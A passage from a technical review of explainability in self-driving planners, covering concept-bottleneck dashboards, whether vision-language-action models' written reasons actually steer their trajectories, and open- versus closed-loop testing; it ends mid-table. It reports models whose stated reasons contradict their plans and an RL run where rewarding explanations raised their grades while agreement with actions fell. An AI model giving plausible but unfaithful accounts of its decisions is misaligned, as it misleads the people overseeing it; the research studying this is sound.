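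The 2024 results don't support MIT AeroAstro's statement that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The Rundown notes that the validation results in the *Nature* version also show classification errors.

### The traffic cone

The team then put CW-Net into a Motional car and drove it on a closed course and a private lot with an experienced safety driver. They chose a highly experimental planner partly because it would do more surprising things.

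At one place the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The dashboard showed the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaking shortly before each stop, though no vehicle was there. The researchers removed the cone and drove the route again. The car stopped in the same place, and both its speed and the concept score followed nearly the same course as before. (The distances between the two runs were 1.6 or less, compared with more than 200 on average for randomly chosen events.)

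The rerun shows that the car would stop without the cone. Kenny and colleagues also conclude that the car stopped because the planner wrongly detected a stopped vehicle. Removing the cone didn't test this explanation, though it is plausible because the stopped-vehicle score feeds the decision and the car tended to slow down in their tests when the score rose above 0.5. The score describes a scene together with a candidate trajectory, and a trajectory that brakes to a halt may resemble the training examples with a stopped vehicle because it brakes. The planner could then choose to stop for some other reason, and the dashboard would still display a high score for the chosen trajectory.

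In a similar case, which the team left out of their main results, the car braked for no visible reason while the same concept was active, but later analysis traced the stop to a failure in the trajectory generator. The concept layer only ranks the candidates it receives, so if the generator supplies no good way to keep driving, the car will stop whatever the scores are.

A direct test for the cone would be to set the stopped-vehicle score to zero for every candidate in the recorded frames and recompute the rewards. If the planner would then keep driving, the score was needed for the stop. The test only requires rerunning one small network. Its absence from the 2024 paper is surprising, because the main advantage of a bottleneck is that it allows such changes.

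### The parked cars

The car also stopped repeatedly just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the cause, but the dashboard showed "close to another vehicle", and there were cars parked alongside. After the driver moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on, that score fell and the car drove off.

In this case the team used a variant in which the original planner drives as usual and the classifier reads the same activations in parallel. The concept layer was therefore only a probe, not a bottleneck, and the score could not have caused the stop. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this variant may be less faithful, but they argue that explanations of this kind are often good enough.

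Moving the car also isolates the cause less well than removing the cone, because it changed the car's position relative to everything, including the zone. The concept's precision is only 0.10, so a high score alone is weak evidence of what is nearby. Since the planner receives a list of objects, the engineer could instead delete the parked cars from the list and leave the car where it was. If the car then moved off, that would support the dashboard's explanation and count against the driver's.

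### The cyclist

In the third case, the driver switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist, at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, even though its score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. A passenger would have concluded from the stops that it handled cyclists well, but the driver noticed the low scores and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

The perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no input features for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit the rider. A rule-based backup system overruled the planner and stopped the car. A closed-loop test that recorded only collisions would have passed this planner, because the backup system prevented the collision.

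This is the best of the three cases because the researchers found the fault independently of the concept scores. The low score gave the engineers a good reason to investigate, but they needed the investigation to diagnose the fault because the score could have had other causes. The classifier had an F1 score of zero for cyclists even on held-out data, and Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few cyclists or that the extra weighting of rare concepts had not worked. The dashboard would have looked the same if the planner had information about the cyclist and only the classifier had missed them.

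### Studies with people

Kenny and colleagues tested whether the explanations that had changed the driver's mind would also change other people's. They showed 120 people recruited online videos of the three events. One group read CW-Net's explanation, and the other read that the car had learned from human demonstrations. Both groups then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the driver's initial, mistaken belief about why the car had acted that way.

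| Event | Difference between groups (Cohen's $d$) |
|---|---|
| Cyclist | 1.39 |
| Traffic cone | 1.04 |
| Parked cars | 0.83 |
| All three, averaged for each person | 1.58 |

Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations, and 0.8 or more counts as large. The average rating was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without.

The effect is large, but the control group received no information about the events, and any specific alternative explanation might have lowered its confidence in the driver's idea. The discarded case suggests that even a wrong explanation can do this. The trajectory generator caused that stop and the explanation named a different cause, but the explanation group still agreed significantly less with the driver. The rating measures whether people give up the driver's idea, so it can improve when they adopt another false one.

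Later studies used a better measure, asking people to predict what the car would do, with recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. According to The Rundown, one study had nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another analysed 99 participants who saw either concept explanations or information about speed and steering. The researchers report that the explanations improved predictions, including for surprising events in the larger study. Information about speed and steering is a stronger comparison than a generic sentence because it can also help people predict the car's next move.

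A human was driving when the team made the Las Vegas recordings, so the planner's choices had no effect on the traffic. The studies therefore did not test whether a safety driver who sees the scores would take over in time, and nobody has shown that CW-Net reduces crashes. The Rundown reports that, on their project page, the researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. They add that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display must not distract drivers.

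### Information hidden in the scores

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the decision depends only on the concept scores. $R'$ does receive only those scores, but a score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after. Researchers call this concept leakage.

Suppose a stopped vehicle is ahead, so the correct score is 1 for every candidate. The classifier gives 0.93 to a trajectory that brakes gently and 0.91 to one that brakes hard. Under the usual concept loss, $-\ln c$, the losses are 0.07 and 0.09, so training does little to remove the difference. The reward layer can then use it to pick gentle braking. The driver sees "approaching stopped vehicle: 93%" and cannot tell that the choice depended on the 0.02 difference between the scores.

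CW-Net seems to rely heavily on such differences. In the eight-concept version, three steering labels, two speed labels and three yes-or-no labels allow at most $3 \times 2 \times 2^3 = 48$ combinations, while the planner has to choose among 146 candidates. Most of the labels describe the current situation, such as being at an intersection, and would be the same for every candidate. If only the steering and speed labels vary between candidates, perfect scores would sort the 146 trajectories into at most six groups. Yet the team reports a ranking accuracy of 94%, which appears to be how often CW-Net picks the same candidate as the original planner, so most of the detail must come from the fractional parts of the scores.

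Some of that detail is legitimate. A score of 0.6 may mean that a vehicle is only just stopping, and 0.95 that it has been standing for a while, and a planner should treat the two differently. To find out how much of the detail is leakage, an engineer can round every score to 0 or 1, retrain the reward layer and measure how much worse the driving gets. In CW-Net, rounding would leave many candidate trajectories tied. A cleaner design might compute the concepts from the scene alone and give the reward layer each candidate's speed and curvature as separate, equally readable inputs, so that the concept scores would not have to encode the trajectory's shape.

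### What the list leaves out

A concept missing from the list should not affect the decision. The eight-concept version has no score for pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. If only the named information passed through, the car could not distinguish a red light from a green one except by its effect on other vehicles. But this version agreed with the original planner in 94% of cases. Either the planner made little use of pedestrians and traffic lights in those scenes, or the scores for other concepts also carried information about them, in which case the dashboard would show a false reason for stopping.

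Designers can lengthen the list, and MIT AeroAstro mentions covering more concepts as a next step. This requires more labels and helps only with things people think of, so the list could still miss the ball rolling into the road. Sparse autoencoders find features without a list, but someone must then name them. Designers can also let some unnamed activations bypass the concept layer. This protects driving performance, but the decision no longer depends only on the named scores.

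Even a short list of concepts can help with debugging, because a stop with no active concept is informative. But the list can't rule out reasons that nobody included.

### A wrong concept that really caused the stop

Even without leakage, a faithful link from concept to action doesn't show that the concept was present on the road. If the classifier gives a high score for a stopped vehicle when the lane is empty, and the car brakes because of that score, the explanation is faithful to the car's decision but wrong about the road. A passenger who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" may look for the vehicle or simply trust the car.

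Kenny and colleagues regard such mistakes as useful. They argue that if a planner has not learned to separate red lights from green ones, poor concept scores will reveal why it fails to stop, so poor separation "would never be an issue". This is reasonable when the planner is at fault, as with the cyclist. But the team trained the classifier afterwards, on frozen activations, and a classifier can miss information that the original planner used. An engineer who then collects more recordings of red lights would be trying to fix the planner when the fault is in the classifier. One way to check is to train a second classifier of a different design on the same activations. If it separates the lights easily, the activations contained the information and the concept layer lost it.

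The explanation describes the wrapped planner, whose reasons may differ from the original's. Two networks can choose the same trajectory in 94% of cases for different reasons, just as both networks in the dashboard example brake on the recordings for different reasons. This is not a problem while CW-Net drives the car, but it is if engineers use its concepts to judge the planner it replaced.

Kenny and colleagues also acknowledge that while CW-Net can show that a scene resembles training examples with a stopped vehicle, it can't show why. An engineer can investigate this with the methods for whole policies, for example by deleting objects from the input and watching the concept score instead of the trajectory. The result should be easier to interpret because the score measures something narrower than the trajectory does.

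### From an object-based planner to cameras

Kenny and colleagues say their method works with any pretrained network, but none of their published tests used an end-to-end driving policy. The method would best fit an end-to-end trajectory scorer such as GTRS, which also has a vector for each candidate just before its scoring heads. A designer could insert the concept classifier there and leave the camera network frozen. A policy that outputs a single trajectory has no reward layer to replace, so its designer would have to compute the trajectory's positions from the concept scores. Eight scores are probably too few for that, unless they also carry information beyond their named concepts.

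Camera input would also make it harder to find out why a score is wrong. In the cyclist case, the engineers could see that perception had detected the cyclist but the planner's inputs had left the cyclist out. An end-to-end policy has no list of objects between perception and planning, so a low cyclist score could come from the image network, the layers that combine the image with a candidate, or the concept classifier. The engineer would need probes at several depths to tell which.

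## Explanations in words from vision-language-action models

A VLA writes its explanation as a sentence, so it could mention things missing from a concept bottleneck's list, such as a ball rolling into the road. But its planner usually receives the camera images as well as the sentence and may not use the sentence at all, so researchers have to test whether the sentence affects the plan.

### From captions to reasons written first

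Early systems generated a caption for a decision that had already been made. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained one network to control the car from video and another to explain its actions in words, using BDD-X, a set of driving videos with human explanations. They distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state, from rationalizations, which draw only on its output.

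To make captions introspective, researchers have tied them to the driving controller's attention map. *A Survey of Explainable AI* describes two ways they tried. Either both networks used the same map, or the caption network had its own map and training penalised differences between the two. This makes the caption describe things in the regions the controller attended to, but the reason it gives can still be wrong, because an attention map doesn't show how the controller processed those things.

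Many newer models write the reason before planning the trajectory, so the reason can at least influence the plan. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, warns that a trajectory that follows a reason was not necessarily caused by it.

### How Alpamayo-R1 learns to write reasons

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model from the same family as the Alpamayo 1 that Panda and colleagues tested by removing objects. The model works through a sequence of four parts,

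$$[\,o_{\text{image}},\; o_{\text{egomotion}},\; c,\; \tau\,],$$

where $o_{\text{image}}$ stands for the camera images, $o_{\text{egomotion}}$ for the car's recent motion, $c$ for the written reason and $\tau$ for the planned trajectory. Each part can depend on all the parts before it.

NVIDIA's team found that the reasons in existing datasets were often vague, mentioned irrelevant things such as sunny weather, or cited events that happened only after the decision. They therefore labelled their own recordings in a fixed order:

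1. Find the moment of decision, usually about half a second before the car reacts.
2. Look only at the two seconds before that moment and note what could matter, such as a stopped car or a red light.
3. Look at the next six seconds and choose at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list.
4. Write a sentence that links the decision to causes noted in step 2.

The dataset has 700,000 video segments. Models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels, and the team aimed to have people verify about a tenth. The second step keeps future events out of the labels, but the labeller still has to guess why the driver slowed down. If the driver slowed out of habit while a pedestrian stood nearby, the label will probably give the pedestrian as the reason. The driving model therefore learns to give plausible reasons for a manoeuvre, and the labels contain no information about how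 that model makes decisions.

A separate decoder produces the trajectory. It reads the keys and values that the language model's attention layers computed for the images, the car's motion and the words of the reason. The decoder starts with random accelerations and curvatures $a_0$ and refines them in small steps,

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, c),$$

where $v$ is the correction the decoder has learned to make, $o$ the images and motion, $\delta$ the step size (0.1 by default) and $t$ the progress from 0 to 1. Because $v$ depends on both $o$ and $c$, the decoder can use the reason but can also learn to plan from the images and motion alone.

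### Rewarding agreement between reason and action

After training the model on the labelled examples, the team used reinforcement learning with three rewards. For the first, a large reasoning model graded each written reason from 0 to 5 against the reference label. For the second, a simple program converted the trajectory into actions such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate". This consistency reward was 1 if the actions matched the written decision in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The third reward depended on the trajectory itself, including collisions and comfort.

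| Training | Trajectory error | Grade for the reason | Agreement of reason and action | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for the reason | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the team rewarded the model only for its explanations, the grades for those explanations rose by almost half, but they matched its trajectory less closely. A developer who judged the model by its explanations would have thought it had improved.

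The consistency reward restored the agreement, but it doesn't require the trajectory to follow from the reason. The network gets the same reward if it fits the sentence to a manoeuvre it would have planned anyway, or derives both from the image. A score of 0.85 therefore shows that the sentence usually matches the action, but it doesn't show that changing the sentence would change the action.

### What the reasons added to the driving

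The team compared Alpamayo-R1 with a model trained on the same recordings without reasons. In an open-loop test, each model produced six trajectories, and only the one closest to the human's counted. With route information, the average error over six seconds fell from 0.834 metres without reasons to 0.794 with them on ordinary scenes, and from 0.994 to 0.868 on difficult ones. A model that named its actions without giving causes had errors of 0.821 and 0.928 metres. Stating the action accounts for some of the gain, and giving causes seems to add a little more.

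In closed-loop simulation, the car left the road in 11% of scenarios, down from 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which NVIDIA presents as a 25% reduction. With 75 scenarios, the one-point drop amounts to less than one scenario, and the uncertainties are two to three percentage points. The distance driven per at-fault event hardly changed.

These results suggest that training with reasons produces a better planner, but they don't show that the planner needs to write out reasons while driving. This matters for speed as well as explanation, because writing 40 tokens of text takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model spends on each decision.

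### SimLingo's instructions for the same scene

*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that when every recording comes with one description and one action, as is usual in training data, the network can work out the action from the image and never use the words. The researchers therefore paired the same image with several instructions, each with its own trajectory. One instruction might call for a lane change, another for slowing down, and another for driving into a traffic cone. Because the image doesn't change, the network can predict the right trajectory only by using the words.

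They generated the alternative trajectories in CARLA by simulating what the car would do while other road users kept to their recorded paths. They call the task Action Dreaming because the car never had to carry out the dangerous trajectories. A flag in the prompt sets whether the model should follow the instruction or refuse it if unsafe. Half of the training samples come from this task and half from ordinary expert driving.

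SimLingo also writes a commentary before each action. Its labels are better grounded than Alpamayo-R1's because the expert driver was a program. When the program slowed for a vehicle ahead, Renz and colleagues could look up which vehicle its speed rule had used.

Action Dreaming trains the model to follow instructions in the prompt, but this doesn't guarantee that its actions follow its own commentary. In the ordinary driving samples, the commentary and the action always fit the same image, so the network can still predict the action from the image and ignore the commentary. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to replace the commentary and see whether the trajectory changes.

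### Editing the reason and replanning

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran this kind of test on four other models. The team, from the South Korean university KAIST, let each model write its reason, edited the text, and had the model plan again with the same images, ego status and random seed. For a reason such as "slow down for the pedestrian", the edits work like this:

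| Edit | Text the planner receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Filler | Dots and line breaks of the same length |
| Swap | A conflicting decision from another scene |
| Rewrite | A contrary decision written by a language model |
| Negation | A fixed phrase that contradicts the original decision |
| Paraphrase (control) | The same decision in other words |

If $a_{\text{self}}(s)$ is the trajectory for scene $s$ with the original reason and $a_T(s)$ the trajectory after edit $T$, the raw effect is the distance between them,

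$$d_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big).$$

$D$ is the average distance between the two trajectories or the distance between their endpoints. Any change of wording may disturb a network a little, so the team subtracts the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T(s) = d_T(s) - d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s).$$

If an edit moves the trajectory by 0.7 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.2 metres, the edit has an effect of 0.5 metres. The effect is negative if the paraphrase moves the trajectory more than the edit does. Finally, the team divides the average effect by the distance the trajectory moves when they blank the model's cameras. If blanking moves it by 2.5 metres, an average effect of 0.5 metres counts as 20%.

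AutoVLA generates its trajectory as a continuation of its own text. Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, use the separate decoder described above. ORION's planner works from the planning token that Babu and colleagues probed and doesn't receive the text directly. The team used 799 scenes from DriveLM, which is based on nuScenes, and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The table gives average effects in metres and, in brackets, as a percentage of the camera effect.

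| Model and data | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negation | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 (19%) | 0.393 (17%) | 0.012 (1%) | 0.196 (8%) | 0.016 (1%) | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 (26%) | 0.440 (17%) | 0.112 (4%) | 0.261 (10%) | 0.037 (1%) | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 (7%) | 0.194 (8%) | 0.022 (1%) | −0.018 (−1%) | 0.107 (4%) | 2.41 |
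| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 (7%) | 0.027 (1%) | 0.070 (2%) | 0.483 (15%) | 0.101 (3%) | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 (0%) | 0.098 (3%) | 0.475 (14%) | 0.639 (19%) | 0.600 (18%) | 3.28 |

Deleting the text or making it meaningless changed AutoVLA's and ORION's planning more than rewriting it to state a false decision. The rewritten decisions still had some effect on AutoVLA, so the meaning of its text matters somewhat. Deletion may have a large effect only because a gap where the model normally has a reason disrupts its planning.

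Alpamayo-1.5 behaved in the opposite way. Deleting its reason moved the trajectory barely more than paraphrasing it did, while all three false decisions had clear effects. Apparently the model can plan from the images when the text is missing, but false text can still distort its plan. Only the rewritten decisions had a strong effect on Alpamayo-R1.

Manalu and colleagues say the two Alpamayo models differ only in their later training, because the released Alpamayo-R1 had no reinforcement learning. This would suggest that reinforcement learning made the planner more sensitive to its reasons. However, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *VLADriveBench* that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

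The camera scale makes it easier to compare models, but it doesn't show how far a planned endpoint should move if the planner followed the edited text. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s and the false decision is to stop, braking at 4 m/s² would leave it about 50 metres short of its original endpoint after 6.4 seconds. A false decision to nudge left within the lane would move the endpoint by perhaps half a metre. The rewritten decisions moved Alpamayo-1.5's endpoint by 2.1 metres on average, which is far too little for the first instruction and more than enough for the second. Because this average combines both kinds of instruction, it can't show how often the model followed the edited text.

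### Whether the trajectory moves the right way

The KAIST team's formula measures distance but not direction, so a planner that sped up after reading "stop" would also score as sensitive to content. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested direction in CARLA by inserting reasons for braking or accelerating while three of the same models drove on empty roads. As a control, they reinserted each model's own text, which left the predicted trajectories unchanged.

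Alpamayo-1.5 changed its plans in the direction the text implied. Text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres on average, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These effects added up as the model drove. After 5.9 seconds with text about a stopped car, it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. The effects were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1.

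ORION's response depended little on the meaning of the text. The team took a reason ORION had written in a run where it braked and inserted it when the road was empty, which shortened the planned distance by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. This agrees with the KAIST result that ORION reacts to meaningless filler.

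Even so, ORION's reasons matched its actions better overall than those of the Alpamayo models. Near an obstacle or junction, its stated speed decision matched its driving in 76 to 98% of cases, depending on the scenario. The stated reason and the action can agree because both depend on the same image, even if the reason doesn't affect the action. A developer who measured only agreement would therefore have wrongly concluded that ORION was the model whose reasons steer the car.

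### Removing the object named in the reason

The KAIST team also tested whether the reasons follow the scene. They took the object that a model had named as the cause of its action, removed it from every relevant camera frame, and let the model write a new reason and plan a new trajectory:

$$c^{-o} \sim p(c \mid x^{-o}), \qquad a^{-o} \sim p(a \mid c^{-o}, x^{-o}),$$

where $x^{-o}$ is the input without the object $o$. They compared three removal tools and chose ObjectClear, which also erases shadows and reflections and which five people rated at 4.61 out of 5 on average. They then discarded scenes in which traces such as the glow of a tail light remained. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

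None of the new reasons referred to the removed object as if it were still there, which shows that the models don't just repeat typical sentences. But the new trajectory didn't always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the text described nudging left because of another vehicle, but the planned path was almost the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occurred.

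The same study compared unedited reasons with the trajectories that followed, using only scenes where the stated reason included a move to the left or right. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would give.

The Alpamayo models' poor result may be due to the measure. Their labels include small sideways nudges within a lane, but the test measures where the trajectory ends relative to the car's starting direction. On a road that bends right with a radius of 200 metres, a car that stays in its lane is about 9 metres to the right after 60 metres. If it nudges half a metre left around a truck, it still ends on the right. AutoVLA's left and right trajectories ended 7 metres apart at the median, so its explanations were probably mostly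 about turns. Measuring the distance from the lane's centre would be fairer to the Alpamayo models.

### The decoupling hypothesis

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, had already proposed the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that written reasons are a by-product of training and don't cause the plan. They built about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, with reasons written by GPT-4.1, and trained versions of the same vision-language model with different information. The full model received images, plus text giving the vehicle's ego status, past positions and navigation goal. The scores below are for three-second plans.

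| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text inputs, written reasons | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images and text inputs | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Text inputs only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasons | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Removing the reasons made no difference to the driving, and neither did removing both the reasons and the images. Removing the text inputs made the driving much worse, though this is partly expected, since a planner needs to know the car's speed.

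These comparisons measure something different from the KAIST test. Comparing two trained models shows whether learning to write reasons improved planning. To find out whether a particular model uses its reasons, researchers have to change the reason and leave the model as it is. Suppose one model has learned to stop when the sentence it writes mentions a red light, and another, trained without sentences, stops when it detects the light in the image. Both get the same score, but deleting the sentence would make the first model drive on.

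Manalu and colleagues make this objection and say the earlier study lacks such a test, but Song and colleagues do report one. They replaced the decision in the full model's reason with an incompatible one from another scene, and the scores stayed at 92.4 and 92.2. The scores should have fallen if the planner had followed the false decisions, so this is evidence that the text had little influence on this model.

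This result is weaker evidence about other models, because the model's scores also hardly changed when Song and colleagues showed it images from a contradictory scene. A planner that ignores its camera images is unlikely to use a sentence describing them. In the KAIST study, blanking the cameras moved the trajectories by more than two metres, so those models did depend on camera input.

A further test showed that Song and colleagues' model relied on the car's past movement instead. When they mirrored the sideways part of that movement, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right, the planned manoeuvre reversed. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote a correct reason for the original direction, so its explanation contradicted its plan.

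### Reasons that help only during training

Written reasons may improve the planner during training even if they don't steer each decision. Learning to name a stopped truck may force the network to represent the truck more clearly, and the planner can then use that representation directly. Alpamayo-R1's gains are consistent with this, as is the finding that its successor planned much the same after the team deleted its written reason. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) builds on a similar idea and uses language only offline, to produce training signals.

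Song and colleagues found no such benefit, but their test was so easy that a model without images did equally well. Alpamayo-R1 improved most on difficult scenes. NVIDIA could test where the benefit comes from by removing the reasons from the trained model and measuring its error on those scenes. If the error stayed at 0.868 metres, the benefit would come from training.

This would justify the effort of labelling reasons but weaken the case for showing them to passengers, because a sentence that helped train the network doesn't explain why the car is braking now.

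### Scenes that leave no choice

A planner may also be right to change its trajectory only slightly when its text is altered. If a stopped car blocks the lane, it should brake even when its text wrongly describes the road as clear. Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5 in a simulator by inserting "road is clear" text when there was an obstacle ahead. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane. But the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. Without the false text, it always stopped.

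The influence of a reason therefore seems to depend on how clearly the images show the hazard. This may explain why the text had a strong effect on an empty road but a modest average effect in the KAIST study's recorded traffic. However, Alpamayo-1.5 was trained on real recordings, and Nguyen and colleagues expect the text to have less influence on images like those.

Correctly relying on the scene over the text would not explain the results for AutoVLA and ORION, because filler affected both models more than false decisions did. Nor would it make the stated reason faithful, since a planner that would have braked whatever the sentence said did not brake because of it. A more informative test would use scenes with two safe options, such as passing a stopped truck on either side, and check whether changing the reason changes the side the planner chooses.

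*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asks models to plan for a changed situation, for example as if a green light were red, and provides a reference trajectory for it. Most models either over-reacted or kept their original plan. Across 13 models, accuracy on questions about causes was not significantly correlated with trajectory accuracy. However, the images still showed the original scene, so a model that kept its plan may have relied on the images rather than the prompt.

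When a driving model relies on its text, the reasons it gives are faithful, but a false reason is dangerous, as the pedestrian trials show directly. ORION largely ignores what its text means, which makes it robust against errors in the text but makes the text a poor explanation. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that neither design is satisfactory.

### Reasons as a warning signal

A change in a model's written reason could alert engineers to trouble even if the reason doesn't cause the action. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor input in eight ways and compared its outputs before and after. When the stated reason changed, the trajectory moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. Severe disturbances probably change both, so this doesn't show that the change in reason moved the trajectory.

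*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) instead checks during driving whether the stated reason matches the trajectory. Such a check could have caught the error when Song and colleagues' model gave reasons for a left turn but planned a right one. If neither the reason nor the trajectory accounted for a pedestrian, the check would miss the error because the two would still match.

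## Testing a diagnosis in closed-loop simulation

A written reason, a saliency map or an active feature can suggest why a policy fails, but an engineer still has to test the suggestion. Suppose the engineer suspects that a policy has learned to brake whenever the car is stationary, and retrains it to remove the habit. In an open-loop test, the speed input comes from the recorded drive. A policy that still has the habit makes a few wrong predictions when the light turns green, but its plans look right again once the recorded driver moves off. In a closed-loop test, the same policy controls the car, so the car stays at the light.

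### What a recording can't settle

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built AD-MLP, a small planning network that uses neither cameras nor lidar and that they call an impractical toy. It receives 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in the last four frames, its velocity and acceleration, and the route command. Its average displacement error on nuScenes was 0.29 metres, lower than the 0.37 metres of the camera-based planner VAD and the 1.03 metres of UniAD. Its collision rate was 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for VAD, a difference of only two or three samples in 4,819.

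The past positions came from a human driver, so they may reveal part of the trajectory the model has to predict. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed them in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* and kept only the velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and route command. They called this version Ego-MLP. They also measured how often planned trajectories hit a kerb.

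| Planner | Displacement error | Collision rate | Kerb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP (no images) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, ego status given to its planner | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, no ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, ego status given to its planner | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, no ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

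Ego-MLP does as well as the full systems on the two usual measures because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually enough. It does worse than both full systems only on the kerb measure.

Li and colleagues then changed VAD's inputs. Blanking the images reduced its detection score to zero but raised its displacement error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. The images still had some influence, since blanking them raised the kerb collision rate by half. Halving the speed input raised the displacement error to 3.19 metres, though any planner relies partly on the vehicle's speed.

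Withholding ego status from VAD more than triples its displacement error, but the increase doesn't show whether VAD lost a shortcut, useful information or both.

A better open-loop score can mislead too. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, to follow whole routes. Among related versions, the one trained longer on human recordings had the lowest displacement error but added the most at-fault failures in closed loop.

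Open-loop tests are more informative when the recordings are more varied. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which covers a wider range of driving than nuScenes, AD-MLP had the highest displacement error and also drove worst in closed loop.

### Drawn streets and rebuilt streets

Closed-loop simulators differ in how realistic their images are and in which road users respond to the car.

| Environment | Images | Other road users |
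|---|---|---|
| CARLA, including Bench2Drive | Computer graphics | React to the car |
| NAVSIM, first version | Real recordings | Replay the recording |
| NAVSIM, second version | Real recordings, plus views rendered in advance | Vehicles react by a simple rule, pedestrians replay the recording |
| NeuroNCAP | Rendered from a reconstructed real drive | Arranged to threaten a crash |
| HUGSIM | Rendered from a reconstructed real drive | Vary with the scenario |
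| AlpaSim, 2026 challenge | Rendered from a reconstructed real drive | Replay the recording |

CARLA's images are the least realistic, but an engineer can place any object anywhere and repeat the scene. Scores on Bench2Drive are now high. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports a driving score of 92.4 for its planner, which receives a list of objects instead of sensor data. The best camera-based policy in its comparison, HiP-AD, scores 86.8, and the rule-based expert scores 97.0. The learned policies' scores overstate how well they would do on unfamiliar streets, because the test towns also appear in the training data (*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, 2024).

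Cao and colleagues call the second version of NAVSIM pseudo-simulation. After its first four-second plan, the policy plans again from several rendered views, whose positions lie up to 2 metres to either side of the human's endpoint and at 5-metre intervals along the road. If the first plan ended at $\hat{x}$ and view $i$ starts at $x^i$, its score counts with the weight

$$w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = 0.1,$$

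so the views nearest the endpoint decide the second score. The final result is the product of the first score and this weighted average. The method shows whether a policy can recover from being slightly off course, though still not in a continuous closed loop.

Simulators built from recordings render new camera images at every step. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) used a neural network that learns a scene from a real drive and renders it from new positions. It added dangerous situations modelled on Europe's official crash tests. In these situations, planners that did well in open loop showed critical flaws. NeuroNCAP gives credit for avoiding the crash and, according to *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), for reducing the speed of impact. *HUGSIM* (2024) describes another photorealistic simulator of this type. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), NVIDIA's AlpaSim uses a renderer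 to supply the images and a separate ground surface and map to detect collisions and departures from the road.

Gao and colleagues ran the same policies in several of these environments. The AlpaSim score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from its route, and otherwise depends on progress. Odyssey is a set of 100 longer routes rebuilt from recordings.

| Policy | Trained in AlpaSim | NAVSIM (EPDMS) | AlpaSim (0–1) | HUGSIM (0–1) | Odyssey (0–100) |
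|---|---|---|---|---|---|
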